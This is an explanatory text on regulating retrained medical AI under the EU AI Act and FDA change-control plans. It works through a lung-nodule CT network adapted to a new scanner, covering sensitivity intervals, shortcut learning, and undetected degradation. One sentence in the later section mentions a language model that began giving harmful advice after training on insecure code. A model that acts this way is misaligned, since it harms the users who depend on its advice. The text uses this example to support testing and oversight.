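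Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose a network looks for lung nodules on CT scans and misses 10% of them, and radiologists who rely on it catch only half of those it misses. If the provider retrains the network on their reports, 5% of all the nodules will be labelled as healthy tissue, and the network will learn to keep missing them. The provider could reduce this risk by checking some of the reports against biopsies or follow-up scans.

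These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The Commission can limit duties that overlap with equivalent duties in product law, so some details for medical devices may still change.

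Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is debatable whether new weights in an unchanged architecture count as a significant design change. If they do, a manufacturer could avoid the new requirements by not updating an old model, even if an update would make it more accurate.

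### A network meets a new scanner

Suppose the manufacturer of the nodule network wants it to work with a new CT scanner, B, as well as the original, A. B's images have a different texture, so the manufacturer retrains the network on images from both. In a similar FDA example, the plan for software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays allows the manufacturer to add new X-ray machines.

The first test is whether the new version finds nodules on images from B. Suppose the plan requires the whole 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be above 85%. If the network finds 46 of 50 nodules, its measured sensitivity is 92%, but the interval runs from 81% to 97%, so the network fails. If it finds 364 of 400, its measured sensitivity is 91%, but the interval runs from 88% to 93%, so it passes.

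The manufacturer also has to retest the network on A, because retraining can make it worse at tasks it could already do. The manufacturer should report sensitivity and specificity separately for each scanner and for important patient groups.

The choice of hospitals matters too. Suppose the training images from B came from a cancer clinic where 60% of patients have nodules. The network might learn to treat B's image texture as evidence of a nodule, much as ALVINN, the self-driving van's network, learned to steer by the grass. If its sensitivity on B is 98% and its specificity is 70%, its accuracy at the clinic will be 87%. That figure alone wouldn't show that at an ordinary hospital, where 10% of patients have nodules, its accuracy would be only 73% and 27% of all patients would get a false alarm.

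Whether the manufacturer then needs a new review depends on what the original plan contained:

| Change | United States | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for B was in the plan, and the network passes every test | No new authorisation | Probably no new assessment |
| Retraining for B was not in the plan | New authorisation if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if it may affect compliance |
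| The network was approved for CT but will now read MRI scans | New authorisation, unless the plan covered it | Probably a new assessment |
| The network will also diagnose pneumonia | New authorisation | New assessment, because its purpose has changed |

In the EU, the manufacturer must also follow the separate medical device law, under which the planned retraining may still count as a significant change and require a new assessment, even if the AI Act doesn't require one. *The proposed reform* describes a proposal to add change control plans to the medical device law as well, which would remove some of this conflict.

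### Approval without an explanation

Medicine often relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. Whether the nodule network finds the nodule matters most to a patient, and tests on patients measure that directly. A regulator that demanded an explanation might well get a persuasive but wrong one, because researchers can easily produce convincing explanations of random networks.

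The comparison with aspirin is less reassuring for updates, because aspirin's molecule stays the same, while retraining can change how a network reaches its answers. Evidence from before the update is then less useful, and new tests have to reveal any new faults. They will miss some, because a few hundred test patients may well include nobody with a rare kind of nodule.

Behavioural testing is probably better suited to a narrow device than to a general-purpose language model. The nodule network can only produce scores for nodules, so its manufacturer can list most of the ways it might fail. Tests of coding alone could have missed the change in the language model that gave harmful advice after training on insecure code. Interpretability could help by suggesting what to test, even when it can't explain the whole network. If an engineer suspects that the nodule network is using the scanner's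 texture, for example, the manufacturer can test it on healthy patients from several hospitals that use B.

The plans also limit how far a device can adapt, because they cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee when it applies for approval. According to *The proposed reform*, foreseeing these changes is often impossible for innovative devices. Manufacturers in the EU often sell static models to avoid the cost and paperwork of reassessment, so strict rules on updates may leave patients with models that slowly go out of date.

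Regulators may not notice such a decline. *AEGIS* points out that gradual degradation isn't a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it. If the nodule network's sensitivity fell from 91% to 88%, it would miss three more of every 100 nodules, and each one would look like an ordinary mistake. A hospital could detect the decline only by regularly comparing the network's answers with confirmed diagnoses.
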